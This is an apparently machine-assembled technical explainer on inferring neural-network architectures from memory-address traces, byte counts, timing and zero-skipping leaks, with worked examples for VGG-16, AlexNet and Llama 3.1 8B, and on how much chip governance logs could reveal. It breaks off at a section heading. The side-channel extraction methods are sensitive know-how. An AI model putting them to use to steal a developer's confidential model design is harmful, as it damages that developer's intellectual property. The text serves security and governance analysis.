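# Recovering neural network architecture from memory traffic, timing and emissions, and the leakage risk of governance logs

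## What a network's architecture is and how running it leaves traces

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a series of simple calculations called layers. Its developers choose the layers, and this choice is the network's architecture. They then train the network, which sets the millions or billions of numbers inside the layers, called weights. Many companies keep their architectures confidential. Since at least 2018, though, security researchers have published ways to work out an architecture without seeing the program or its weights. They do this by observing which memory locations the chip accesses as it runs the network, how long each step takes, or how much power the chip draws.

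Researchers in AI governance have proposed that chips record similar measurements of their own activity, so that a regulator or treaty partner can check what people use them for. If an attacker can infer a network's architecture from a chip's behaviour, someone reading these records might be able to as well. How much they could learn depends heavily on how detailed the records are.

### Layers, weights and activations

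The simplest kind of layer, the fully connected layer, takes a list of numbers and computes each output number as a weighted sum of the whole list. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs therefore needs a grid of 4,096 × 16,384 weights, about 67 million. A convolutional layer, common in networks for images, slides small grids of weights (filters) across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Other layers have few or no weights. A ReLU layer replaces negative numbers with zero, a pooling layer shrinks the image, and an add layer sums the outputs of two earlier layers.

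The numbers that one layer passes to the next are activations. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations are new for every input.

*Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) defines a network's architecture as the number of layers, their types, sizes and connections, and the simple function, such as ReLU, that follows each weighted sum. A fully connected layer's size is its number of outputs, while a convolutional layer's size is the number of filters, their width and the step by which they move. The layers often form a simple chain, but some networks have shortcuts that carry one layer's output past several others. *Cache Telepathy* calls all of these properties "hyper-parameters", whereas *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019) uses that word only for training settings such as the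 learning rate, which are not part of the architecture.

Both fully connected and convolutional layers reduce to matrix multiplication (GEMM). Suppose a fully connected layer has N inputs and M outputs, and the chip processes a batch of B examples at once. The software stacks the examples into a matrix of B rows and N columns, multiplies it by the N × M matrix of weights, and gets a B × M matrix of activations. For convolution, a common method that Yan and colleagues describe first stretches each patch of the image into a column and each filter into a row. If the image has D channels (three for a colour photograph) and the layer has F filters, each R pixels wide and high, the filter matrix has F rows and D × R² columns.

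The same rule applies to language models, because attention, the operation that relates the words of a text to one another, also uses fully connected layers. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calls a deep learning model "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications". An observer who learns the dimensions of the matrices knows most of the dimensions of the layers, because the two are largely the same.

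### One layer's path through an accelerator

Developers run large networks on accelerators, chips specialised for neural network arithmetic. The main kinds are the GPU (graphics processing unit), a market Nvidia dominates, and Google's TPU (tensor processing unit). The weights of a large network do not fit on the processor die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, so they are kept in a much larger off-chip memory beside it. Nvidia's A100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of off-chip memory, while the largest on-chip store shared by its 108 processors holds 40 megabytes, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*.

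How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* follows a single matrix multiplication through a TPU, and one of its worked problems uses a layer of the size above (4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs), with one byte per number. The chip first copies chunks of the weights and input activations from off-chip memory into a small on-chip memory. It then feeds blocks of them to the multiplication unit and copies the results back to off-chip memory chunk by chunk. Copying and arithmetic overlap, so the multiplication unit is rarely idle. For a batch of 256 examples, the chip reads about 67 megabytes of weights and 1 megabyte of activations, and writes 4 megabytes of new activations. On the chip in the problem, this takes roughly 90 microseconds. The next layer begins by reading those 4 megabytes from the addresses where this layer wrote them.

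That hand-over leaves a pattern in the chip's reads and writes. While a finished network is answering queries, the chip reads the weights but never writes them. It writes activations and reads them back a little later, and Hu and colleagues point out that no other data in the network behaves this way. When a layer reads from an address that an earlier layer wrote to, this therefore suggests that the two layers connect.

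On a GPU the unit of work is the kernel, a small program that the main processor launches on the chip. Horace He (2022), in *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles*, compares the arithmetic units to a factory and off-chip memory to its warehouse. Each kernel reads its inputs from that memory and writes its results back. Kernels and layers do not match one to one, so an observer cannot find the number of layers just by counting kernels. According to Hu and colleagues, a single convolutional layer can become more than ten kernels, because Nvidia's software library chooses at run time among seven ways of computing a convolution. They put a typical network at 65 to 1,500 kernels. Compilers also merge several operations into one kernel. Horace He's example takes the cosine of a list of numbers twice in a row. Two separate kernels need two reads and two writes, while one merged kernel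 needs one of each, because the intermediate result never goes to off-chip memory.

Caches also hide some memory traffic. A cache is a small, fast memory on the die that holds copies of recently used data. When it already holds the data a kernel needs, no request goes to off-chip memory. In the example, the 4 megabytes of output would fit in the A100's 40-megabyte cache, so the next layer might read all of it from there, and someone watching the memory chips would see no read. The 67 megabytes of weights would not fit. Hu and colleagues add that Nvidia's library gives weights more of the cache than it gives activations, and that activations which a distant layer needs much later have usually left the cache by then, so those reads do show up off-chip. This helps an attacker, because long-range connections are the hardest to guess.

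Memory traffic can also make a layer look bigger than it is, because kernels often read the same input more than once, as NVIDIA notes. A TPU can load a later layer's weights while it is still computing the current one, so traffic for one layer appears while another is running.

### Side channels, and why encryption leaves them open

A side channel is a by-product of computation that reveals something about the computation. For neural networks, Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, list power consumption, memory access patterns, timing differences and electromagnetic emissions. An attacker can use these without breaking into the program or finding a bug in it. Some attacks require a probe on the device, while others need only a program running on the same processor as the network. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025)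 contrasts these attacks with the other main way of stealing a model, sending it many queries and studying the answers.

Memory traffic still leaks information when the contents of memory are encrypted. The processor must send the memory chip an address to get data back, and ordinary memory encryption scrambles the data but leaves the address readable. An observer can therefore see where each request goes, whether it is a read or a write, how many requests there are and when they come. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who sees the addresses but never the data. Hiding the addresses as well requires a technique such as oblivious RAM, which moves data around and adds dummy requests until the pattern carries no information, but the extra requests take time.

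Encryption of this kind is now sold commercially. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a mode that keeps weights and data encrypted in GPU memory and on the links between chips, so a data centre's owner can run a customer's model without being able to read it. It is less clear whether such a mode also hides a language model's architecture. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and make a similar sequence of memory accesses for each. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of protected hardware, warns that another customer on the same machine may be able to observe that sequence, and reports that nobody has yet studied the question systematically.

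### Three levels of detail

Records of a chip's activity differ enormously in how much they hold, and the example layer gives a sense of scale.

The fullest record is an address trace, a time-stamped list of every memory read and write that gives the address of each but not the data transferred. *Neural ORAM*, a paper on hiding memory access patterns, assumes an attacker who has this list. If each request moves 64 bytes, the example layer alone adds more than a million lines to the trace. The trace records the amount of data moved and the links between layers.

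A profile is a record of counters for each kernel, such as its duration and the bytes it read and wrote. Programmers collect profiles to find out why their code is slow. The tool described in NVIDIA's *Kernel Profiling Guide* inserts itself into the application, detects each kernel launch and gathers the counters the user has requested. In a profile, the example layer takes up one line or a few, showing 90 microseconds, 68 megabytes read and 4 megabytes written. These amounts still bear on layer size, but the profile omits the memory addresses, which are direct evidence of which layer feeds which. Some profiles add up the counters over a whole run, leaving a single line for the entire network. NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide* warns that the number and type of counters collected strongly affect how much profiling slows the program.

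Telemetry is coarser still. It measures a machine at regular intervals, regardless of what the machine is doing. Data centres already collect it to catch faults and plan capacity. The monitoring agent in NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, for example, reports clock speeds and the amount of GPU memory in use, among much else. NVIDIA's standard tool for data centre GPUs takes a reading once a second by default and every 100 milliseconds at the fastest. Its manual page, NVIDIA's *Profiling*, describes the readings as "interval averages, not a kernel trace". The reading for memory activity is the fraction of clock cycles in which any data moved to or from memory. In one second a chip could run the example layer about 11,000 times, and the reading reduces all of that to one number between 0 and 1, so no single layer is visible. The amount of memory in use still puts an upper limit on the size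 of the weights on that chip.

### Identification and reconstruction

Published papers report success at two tasks, identification and reconstruction. Identification means picking the victim's network from a list of known candidates. The attacker runs each candidate beforehand, records the traces it leaves, and finds the closest match to the victim's traces. Reconstruction means working out the layers and sizes of a network that isn't on any such list.

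Identification is much easier than reconstruction, because the record only has to differ between candidates, without showing why. A high identification score means little unless the reader knows how many candidates there were and how similar they were, since telling a small network from one a hundred times its size takes hardly any information. Identification also fails on the networks that are worth stealing because, as Hu and colleagues argue, a library of candidates will not contain a design that nobody has released. Reconstruction can recover such a design, but it may produce several architectures that fit the measurements equally well. The attacker then has to train each of them and compare the results.

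A record good enough for identification could show that a company under inspection runs a particular public model, but exposing a new design of the company's own would require reconstruction.

### Why developers hide architecture, and what a governance log is for

Finding a good architecture is expensive because developers train many variants on the same data and keep the best. Yan and colleagues conclude that the result often has high commercial value. Even small choices can affect how efficiently a model runs, and the effect depends on the chip. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* gives the example of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. Its attention heads have a dimension of 64, which is standard for models that run on GPUs, but Google's TPUs work best with multiples of 256, so the model runs less efficiently on them. A competitor who learns the dimensions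 of a rival's model gets the results of much of this tuning.

Someone who steals an architecture without its weights must still pay for the training data and the training. But knowing the architecture makes other attacks easier, because methods for extracting weights from a model's answers, or for finding out whether a given record was in its training data, usually start from a known architecture. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) removes this requirement for networks built from ReLU layers by guessing the sizes of the hidden layers and checking whether the extraction then behaves as it should. Keeping an architecture secret therefore offers less protection than it did, at least for simple networks.

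A governance log is telemetry or a set of profiles kept so that a regulator, a treaty partner or a chip maker can check how chips are used. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) sorts these checks into three groups. Compute accounting measures how much calculation went into a training run, for laws that apply above a threshold. Workload classification separates AI from other work, and training from everyday use. Detailed verification checks properties of the model or its training data. Proposals differ in what the chip would record, and some go well beyond activity counters. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), for example, proposes that chips occasionally log snapshots of the model's weights.

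Any such scheme would have to protect both user data and intellectual property, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) stresses, and a confidential architecture is intellectual property. The reader of a governance log would receive accurate, ordered measurements from the chip's operator, whereas an attacker has to collect them covertly and they are often noisy.

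## How layer sizes are calculated from the amount of data moved

An observer who knows how many bytes a layer read and wrote can calculate its size, because each amount is a product of the layer's dimensions. The dimensions are whole numbers, and one layer's output is normally the next layer's input, so usually only a few sets of dimensions fit, and sometimes only one.

### Convolutional layers

Suppose an image is W pixels wide, and a filter R pixels wide moves across it S pixels at a time. S is the stride. Designers often add a border of zeros P pixels wide, the padding, so that the filter can also centre on pixels at the edge. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, count the positions the filter can take along one side, which gives the width of the output:

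output width = floor((W + 2P − R) / S) + 1

"Floor" means rounding down, which matters when the last step would carry the filter past the edge. An image 5 pixels wide, with a 3-pixel filter, a stride of 2 and padding of 1, gives an output that is (5 + 2 − 3) / 2 + 1 = 3 pixels wide. The height follows the same formula.

If the image has D channels and the layer has F filters, every filter spans all D channels and produces one output channel. Weerasena and Mishra (2023), in *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*, build their attack on the resulting counts:

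| Data | How many numbers |
|---|---|
| Inputs | input width × input height × D |
| Filters | R² × D × F |
| Outputs | output width × output height × F |

To get bytes, multiply by the bytes per number and, for inputs and outputs, by the number of images in the batch.

Lecture slides hosted by Georgia Tech list about 590,000 weights, 803,000 inputs and 803,000 outputs for one layer of VGG-16, an image classifier. The layer takes a 56 × 56 image with 256 channels and applies 256 filters, each 3 pixels wide. For these dimensions, the formulas give 589,824 weights, 802,816 inputs and 802,816 outputs.

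The attacker has to work backwards. Weerasena and Mishra assume that the attacker knows the size of the first input and solves the layers in order, so the input to this layer is already known to be 56 × 56 × 256. Dividing the 589,824 weights by 256 leaves R² × F = 2,304. Ten pairs of whole numbers satisfy this, from 2,304 filters 1 pixel wide to a single filter 48 pixels wide. Five of them fail because the 802,816 outputs would not divide evenly among the channels. The other five give a square output image, but in four of these the output is at least 112 pixels wide, which would require a border of zeros wider than the filter itself. Only the correct pair remains, 256 filters 3 pixels wide, with a stride of 1 and padding of 1.

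The same counts also distinguish fully connected layers from convolutional ones. In a fully connected layer, the number of weights equals the number of inputs times the number of outputs. For the VGG-16 layer, that product is about 645 billion, a million times the number of weights the chip read, so the layer must be convolutional.

### Why several layers can fit the same amounts

Layer sizes are harder to calculate when an accelerator runs pooling together with convolution, as accelerators often do, because only the pooled output reaches off-chip memory. In a common version of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the second convolutional layer takes a 27 × 27 image with 96 channels and applies 256 filters 5 pixels wide. A pooling layer then shrinks each output channel to 13 × 13. The observer sees the accelerator read 5² × 96 × 256 = 614,400 weights and write 13² × 256 = 43,264 numbers.

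A layer with 64 filters 10 pixels wide, padding of 4 and no pooling has 10² × 96 × 64 = 614,400 weights and 26² × 64 = 43,264 outputs. Both counts are the same as for a layer with 256 filters 5 pixels wide and a 13 × 13 output. The weight counts match because each filter is four times as large but there are a quarter as many. The output counts match because the output has a quarter of the channels but is twice as wide and twice as high.

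Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack that uses timing to reject candidates whose number of multiplications does not match the time the layer took. But the true AlexNet layer needs about 448 million multiplications and the false one about 415 million, so the observer would have to detect a 7% difference on a chip whose speed also depends on how well each layer fits its hardware.

Rounding down causes a smaller ambiguity. In Dumoulin and Visin's example, a 5-pixel image and a 6-pixel image both give a 3-pixel output. Padding can be uncertain for the same reason. With a 227-pixel image, an 11-pixel filter and a stride of 4, padding of 0 and padding of 1 both give an output 55 pixels wide. If the chip supplies the zeros itself, the memory traffic is also the same for both paddings.

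Some settings look the same to an observer. Yan and colleagues point out that a filter of 2 × 4 pixels can't be told apart from one of 1 × 8, but nearly all modern networks use square filters, so assuming a square is fairly safe. They also could not distinguish a pooling layer from a larger stride in the next convolution, since both shrink the image.

When a layer has several candidates, each implies a different input to the next layer. The attacker has to solve the next layer once per candidate and keep the chains in which every layer's output matches the next layer's input. Weerasena and Mishra cite an earlier attack that left 24 possible versions of AlexNet, and they get down to one by also counting the reads on the chip's internal wires in each clock cycle.

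### Reading filters off a matrix multiplication

When software turns a convolution into a matrix multiplication, the filter matrix has F rows and D × R² columns. The image matrix has D × R² rows and one column for each filter position, so it has output width × output height columns. Their product has F rows, one per output channel.

Someone who learns the dimensions of these matrices can work out most of the layer's structure. The number of rows in the filter matrix is the number of filters. The number of columns divided by D, the number of output channels of the previous layer, is the square of the filter width. Mohammadi and colleagues give the example of a 64 × 576 filter matrix that follows a layer with 64 channels. It has 64 filters, and since 576 / 64 = 9, each is 3 pixels wide.

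The division also tests which layers connect. If the previous multiplication had produced 128 channels, 576 / 128 would be 4.5, which is not the square of a whole number, so this layer could not take its input directly from that one. Yan and colleagues use this test to find shortcut connections. The batch size is the number of multiplications in a convolutional layer, which performs one per image, all with the same dimensions. A fully connected layer handles the whole batch in one multiplication.

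Yan and colleagues could measure the dimensions separately by running a program on the victim's processor. An observer of memory traffic sees only the products of those dimensions. For the VGG-16 layer, the stretched image matrix has 2,304 × 3,136 entries, or 7.2 million, nine times as many as the image itself. If the software writes that matrix to off-chip memory, it can mislead an observer who doesn't recognise it as scratch data. Hu and colleagues list the scratch space of Nvidia's software library as a source of noise on a GPU.

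### A transformer example: Llama 3.1 8B

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of nearly identical blocks. Developers often call a whole block a "layer", although it contains several matrix multiplications. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) lists the seven weight matrices in each block of the design that Meta's Llama models use. Four of them (query, key, value and output) belong to attention. The other three (gate, up and down) make up the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

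Transformers are in one respect easier to measure than image classifiers, because the chip has to read all the weights to write each token, and activations add little to the traffic. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, use this to estimate how fast such models can run. The time per token is at least the combined size of the weights and the stored keys and values from earlier tokens, divided by the memory bandwidth. *Sangam* (2025), a proposal for memory chips that do arithmetic, notes that while the model is writing, the number of rows in the input matrix depends only on the batch size. With one sequence at a time there is one row, which is 8 kilobytes for a model 4,096 numbers wide. The weight matrix it multiplies can be more than 33 megabytes, so the number of bytes read is almost exactly the size of the matrix.

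The following example uses byte counts calculated from the published configuration of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, rather than measured. It leaves out the activations, which are small, and assumes two bytes per weight, the format in which an NVIDIA usage example loads the model.

The observer sees a matrix multiplication that reads 33,554,432 bytes of weights and assumes they are the query matrix. This matrix is normally square because its input and output vectors are both as long as the model is wide. At two bytes per weight, it has 16,777,216 weights, so the model's width is the square root of that, 4,096. At one byte per weight, the width would be about 5,792.6, which is impossible because a matrix must have a whole number of rows.

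Once the model's width is known to be 4,096, dividing a matrix's weight count by it gives the matrix's other dimension. If reading a feed-forward matrix moves 117,440,512 bytes, at two bytes per weight it has 58,720,256 weights, and its other dimension is 14,336. Reading the key matrix moves 8,388,608 bytes, which gives 1,024 by the same calculation. The same sequence of amounts repeats 32 times for each token, so the model has 32 blocks.

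Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) confirms all of this, giving a width of 4,096, a feed-forward dimension of 14,336 and 32 blocks. Attention has 32 heads, parallel units that each work on a 128-number slice of the width. Only 8 heads have their own keys and values, so the keys and values are each 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers wide.

The answer does rest on assumptions, though, and other assumptions fit the same three byte counts equally well:

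| Assumption | Width | Query matrix | Key matrix | Feed-forward matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bytes per weight, square query matrix | 4,096 | 4,096 × 4,096 | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4,096 × 14,336 |
| Half a byte per weight, square query matrix | 8,192 | 8,192 × 8,192 | 8,192 × 2,048 | 8,192 × 28,672 |
| Two bytes per weight, square key matrix | 2,048 | 2,048 × 8,192 | 2,048 × 2,048 | 2,048 × 28,672 |

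The square-root test can distinguish two-byte weights from one-byte weights, but not from half-byte weights. The same number of bytes holds four times as many half-byte weights as two-byte weights, which exactly doubles the root. This is a practical problem because developers distribute the same model in several formats. Hugging Face's *Meta Llama 3.1 8B FP8* stores most weights in one byte, and other versions use half a byte.

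Matrices in two Llama models can take up the same number of bytes even though their dimensions differ. The 70-billion-weight model has a width of 8,192 and a feed-forward dimension of 28,672. At half a byte per weight, its query and feed-forward matrices take up exactly as many bytes as those of the 8-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight. The two models can still be distinguished by the key matrix, which takes up 4,194,304 bytes in the larger model and 8,388,608 in the smaller, and by the number of blocks, which is 80 in the larger model and 32 in the smaller.

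For a model that is on no list, the observer would need other evidence of the number format. Half-byte formats usually store a scaling factor with each group of weights, and exact byte counts would reveal these extra bytes. The configuration file of a half-byte Llama 3.1 8B on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, sets the group size at 256. The growth of the stored keys and values is another clue. Each new token adds 1,024 key numbers and 1,024 value numbers per block, so at two bytes per number the attention step reads 4,096 more bytes with each token. In the half-byte alternative from the table, it would read 8,192 more, provided the keys and values still took two bytes per number.

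None of these steps uses a memory address, so a profile that lists the bytes each kernel read would be enough. An average over one second would not be, because it would combine the traffic from all the matrices.

### Merged, split and padded matrices

Real software rarely multiplies by each of the seven matrices separately. vLLM, a program for serving language models, computes query, key and value in one multiplication, and gate and up in another, according to *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026). For Llama 3.1 8B, the combined query, key and value multiplication would read 50,331,648 bytes of weights, or 25,165,824 weights at two bytes each. The square root of that count is not a whole number, so an observer who assumes the matrix is square cannot work out its dimensions this way.

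Merging matrices does little to hide a standard design from an observer who knows which software the victim runs. vLLM, for example, still runs the output matrix separately, and because that matrix is square, its size gives the width of 4,096. Dividing the size of the merged query, key and value matrix by 4,096 gives 6,144. Subtracting 4,096 for the query leaves 2,048, or 1,024 each for the key and value. The same division gives 28,672 for the merged gate and up matrix, twice the 14,336 of the separate down matrix. If the design is unusual, the observer may not know how to divide the total.

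Layer sizes are harder to calculate for mixture-of-experts models, which replace the feed-forward part with many alternatives, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which the same study measured, runs 8 of its 128 experts in a single kernel launch. The bytes this kernel reads are the total for all the experts in use, so an observer has to know how many are in use to calculate the size of one. The model chooses the experts with a small matrix multiplication just before this launch. That matrix has one column per expert, which reveals the total of 128 but not the 8 in use.

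Splitting a model across chips can make the calculated layer sizes wrong but plausible. Large models often need to be split, and the paper on Llama 3 describes a method that cuts individual weight matrices into pieces and puts each piece on a different chip. Suppose four chips share Llama 3.1 8B this way, and the observer has the record of only one. The record shows 8,388,608 bytes for the query matrix. At two bytes per weight, the square root of the number of weights gives a width of 2,048. Using that width, the feed-forward matrix gives 7,168 and the key matrix 512. Every dimension is half its true value, but all are whole numbers and together they describe a plausible smaller model. With two chips, the square root would not be a whole number, so the observer would know that something was wrong.

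An observer can correct the error by adding up the pieces recorded from all four chips, or by knowing how many chips there are. Developers also divide models by block, so each chip runs only some of the blocks. One chip's record then gives the right matrix sizes but too few blocks. Meta used both methods to train its 405-billion-weight model, cutting matrices into eight pieces and the stack of blocks into 16 stages.

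A matrix in memory can be larger than the designer intended, because software often adds rows or columns to reach a size that suits the chip. If a designer chose a width of 4,000 and the software rounded it up to 4,096, the observer would find 4,096. The last matrix of Llama 3.1 8B, which turns the final activations into a score for each token in the vocabulary, also has more rows than the paper suggests. The paper gives a vocabulary of 128,000, but the file on Hugging Face gives 128,256, and the bytes read would match the larger number.

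### Activations that stay in the cache

The calculation for convolutional layers needs the sizes of both the outputs and the weights, so it fails if the activations never reach off-chip memory. Hu and colleagues therefore start with the ReLU layers. On the GPU they tested, more than 98% of a ReLU layer's reads missed the cache and went to off-chip memory, so the bytes read are a good estimate of the true size. A ReLU layer's output is as large as its input, and the sizes of adjacent layers have to match, so this estimate also gives the sizes of the layers around it. The method works less well for the fully connected layers at the end of a network, where the activations are small enough to stay in the cache.

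When a language model writes one token at a time, almost all its activations are small enough to stay in the chip's cache, where an observer of memory traffic can't see them. Llama 3.1 8B would need to process about 5,000 tokens at once before a single set of activations, at 4,096 numbers per token, filled the 40-megabyte cache of an A100. The chip must still read each weight matrix from memory every time it uses it, because the other weights it reads in between, about 15 gigabytes, push the matrix out of the cache. The observer can therefore still find the sizes of the matrices, but loses the write-then-read pattern that would show how they connect.

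Merging kernels also hides activations. If the gate and up multiplications run separately, the chip writes both results to memory, reads them back, combines them and writes the product. The merged kernel in *Cross-Platform Fused MoE Dispatch in Triton* (2026) writes only the product, so five transfers become one. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) removes similar transfers from Llama blocks during training. Neither change makes the weights smaller. The merged gate and up kernel tested in *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) read the same number of bytes as the separate kernels.

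The Apple study also found a case in which the cache hides repeated weight reads from a count of off-chip traffic. When two tokens in a batch were routed to the same expert, the software seemed to read that expert's weights twice. Removing the second read made the program slower, because the chip's cache was already supplying those weights. A count of off-chip reads would therefore include that expert only once, and an observer who divided the total by the number of experts requested would underestimate each expert's size.

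### What the amounts leave out

The values in a matrix can't be worked out from its size in bytes. Two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one trained on medical records and the other on computer code, would read the same number of bytes for each token, so the observer learns neither the weights nor the training data. Chips that save space by not storing zeros are an exception. The amount of data they write depends on the results of the calculation, and Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack that uses this to infer weights.

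The byte counts for the weights also do not reveal the whole architecture. In the Llama example, the observer finds that the query matrix is four times as wide as the key matrix, so four query heads share each key head. But the observer cannot tell from these counts whether the model has 32 heads of 128 numbers or 64 heads of 64 numbers, because both need matrices of the same size.

Most activation functions, which are applied after a weighted sum, are invisible for a similar reason. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh each turn one number into one number, so Yan and colleagues could not identify them from matrix sizes and had to watch for the sigmoid function's own code instead. Llama's feed-forward part is a partial exception. *LLM Inference Acceleration via Efficient Operation Fusion* (2025) explains that it adds a gating step to the standard transformer design, and the extra matrix for that step is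 easy to see in the traffic. But the gating function, SiLU, has no weights, and a developer could replace it with another such function without changing any byte counts.

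## Experiments with complete records of memory addresses

An address trace gives an observer every quantity needed for the calculations above and also shows which layers connect. *Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks Through Side-Channel Information Leaks* (Hua, Zhang and Suh, 2018) showed how to derive an architecture from such a trace. Many later attacks use the same principle, as noted in *SparseLock* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2023), a paper on defending against them.

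### AlexNet and SqueezeNet from encrypted traffic

Hua and colleagues consider an attacker who chooses the images that an accelerator classifies and watches the traffic between the accelerator and its off-chip memory. The data is encrypted, so the attacker can record only the memory addresses.

The attacker first finds where each layer begins. The accelerator finishes one layer before it starts the next, so a new layer has begun when it first reads from a region that it has just written. The regions that it reads but never writes hold the weights. The attacker then counts the distinct addresses in each region to get the sizes of the inputs, weights and outputs, so repeated reads don't affect the result. Finally, the attacker solves for the dimensions that fit these sizes, as in the VGG-16 example above.

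Timing removes some of the false solutions. AlexNet's second layer, for example, moves exactly the same amounts of data as a layer with the same filters, a stride of 2, padding of 1 and no pooling. But the false layer would apply its filters at 169 positions instead of 729, so it would need about 104 million multiplications instead of 448 million and would finish too quickly. Timing does not rule out the layer with 64 filters 10 pixels wide, because it needs almost as many multiplications as the true one.

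For AlexNet, Hua and colleagues found 24 candidates. The first layer has two possible versions, which differ in padding and pooling window size. The second layer also has two, the true version and the one with 64 filters, and each allows only one version of the third layer. The fourth layer has one possible version and the fifth has six, which gives 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 combinations.

The researchers then trained all 24 candidate networks and measured how often each one's first guess was correct, with results from 46.5% to 58.8%. AlexNet, the true network, scored 57.3%, and three of the false candidates did better. An attacker can therefore use training to discard poor candidates, but not to identify the victim's network. This may not matter to a thief who only wants a good network, since the best false candidate is more accurate than the original, but it would matter a great deal to someone checking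 which network a company runs.

SqueezeNet is a harder case because its layers don't form a simple chain. It has an ordinary convolutional layer at each end and eight blocks called fire modules in between. In each module, one small layer feeds two others. Three shortcuts also carry activations past some of the modules. The trace reveals this structure because two layers read from the same memory region where a path splits, and an add layer reads from two regions written by different layers where a shortcut rejoins. The layer sizes are less certain. Hua and colleagues found nine possible versions of the first layer, 12 of the fire modules and two of the last layer, which combine into 329 valid networks. If all the fire modules have the same structure, only nine networks remain.

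Assuming that blocks are identical is reasonable for most large networks, because their designers usually repeat one block many times, but an attacker can't verify it from the sizes alone. To rank the nine candidates, Hua and colleagues trained each for three epochs (passes through the training data), compared with about 70 for the original SqueezeNet. After three epochs, the accuracies differed enough to drop the weak candidates.

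The method depends on the chip sending every layer's output to off-chip memory, which GPUs often don't do, as Hu and colleagues found.

### Counting reads inside the chip

Some accelerators are designed to reuse data. They have a grid of small multipliers, each with its own small memory, and a shared buffer that supplies them. A multiplier may keep one weight for many cycles, or pass an input to its neighbour so the neighbour needn't fetch it. Weerasena and Mishra found that this reuse reveals more than off-chip traffic does, if the attacker can count the reads and writes on the wires between the buffer and the multipliers in each clock cycle.

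One of their examples is AlexNet's second layer on a chip with four rows of 12 multipliers. Its weight count leaves nine possible pairs of filter width and number of filters, not counting filters 1 pixel wide. The attacker narrows them down as follows:

- In the first cycle, the chip reads 40 weights and 10 inputs. The four rows share their inputs, so each row is using 10 weights. This design loads only whole rows of a filter, so any filter up to 10 pixels wide must have a width that divides 10. That excludes widths of 4 and 8.
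- In the second cycle, the chip reads only two new inputs, because the multipliers pass the other eight along. If the filter is 5 pixels wide, each row of multipliers is handling two channels, so each channel needs one new input and the stride is 1. If the filter is 10 pixels wide, the row is handling one channel and the stride is 2.
- The pattern of reads repeats after 27 cycles, so the output is 27 pixels wide. With a stride of 2, a 10-pixel filter could produce that width only with 17.5 pixels of padding, which is impossible.

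Similar checks exclude every other width except 5. The attacker has now ruled out the 10-pixel filter, which Hua and colleagues could not do, and has needed detailed counts for only 27 of the layer's 11 million cycles.

Weerasena and Mishra recovered a single architecture for each of LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16 and YOLOv2, networks with up to 28 layers. Most of the evidence comes from simulations of six accelerators, in which they could read the counts without noise. They also built two of the smaller designs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be rewired, and got the same results. They collected the FPGA counts with counters they had added to their own design. The attacker must also know how the chip is built and how it assigns work to its multipliers.

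Weerasena and Mishra's attacker needs far more access than Hua and colleagues assume. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) divides attackers into three groups: those who can reach only the memory and its bus, those who can attack structures on the chip, and those who insert malicious circuits during design or manufacture. Hua's attacker belongs to the first group, while Weerasena and Mishra's needs the abilities of the second or third, or control of firmware that can read the chip's performance counters.

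### Chips that skip zeros

ReLU layers produce many zeros, and some accelerators save time by not writing them to memory. Hua and colleagues showed that the amount of data these accelerators write leaks information about the weights, even to an attacker who can see only the writes.

In a simplified case, the output is ReLU(w × x + b), where the attacker chooses the input x, and the weight w and constant b are secret. If w is −0.5 and b is 1, the output is positive when x is below 2 and zero otherwise. The attacker raises x until the chip stops writing the output, and learns that b is −2 times w. Doubling both w and b would leave the threshold unchanged, so this test reveals only their ratio.

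The memory accesses that a neural network skips can also reveal information about its users. In *Guessing Outputs of Dynamically Pruned CNNs Using Memory Access Patterns*, Wu, Tiwari and colleagues (2021) used these skipped accesses to infer a dynamically pruned network's output for individual inputs.

Developers often prune a network by setting unimportant weights to zero, then store only the rest. This makes the architecture harder to recover, because the number of weights in memory is no longer the product of the layer's dimensions and the equations fail. Weerasena and Mishra say their method can't be applied directly to such networks either.

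An attack called HuffDuff uses the edges of the image to find a filter's width. Shrivastava and Sarangi, who reproduced it, explain the idea with a one-dimensional image that is zero everywhere except at one pixel. With a filter 5 pixels wide, a non-zero pixel in the middle affects five outputs. At the edge it affects only three, because the other two would lie outside the image, and one step further in it affects four. The attacker moves the pixel inwards and watches how many non-zero outputs the chip writes. The count stops rising at the third position, which gives the filter's width. Pruned filters produce messier patterns, but these still vary with the width.

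Shrivastava and Sarangi report that the HuffDuff attack narrows the possible architectures for pruned versions of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 to between 40 and 70. The signal is strongest in the first layer and weakens with depth. The attack requires specially made inputs, so someone who only receives a record of ordinary use could not carry it out.

### Reading the contents as well

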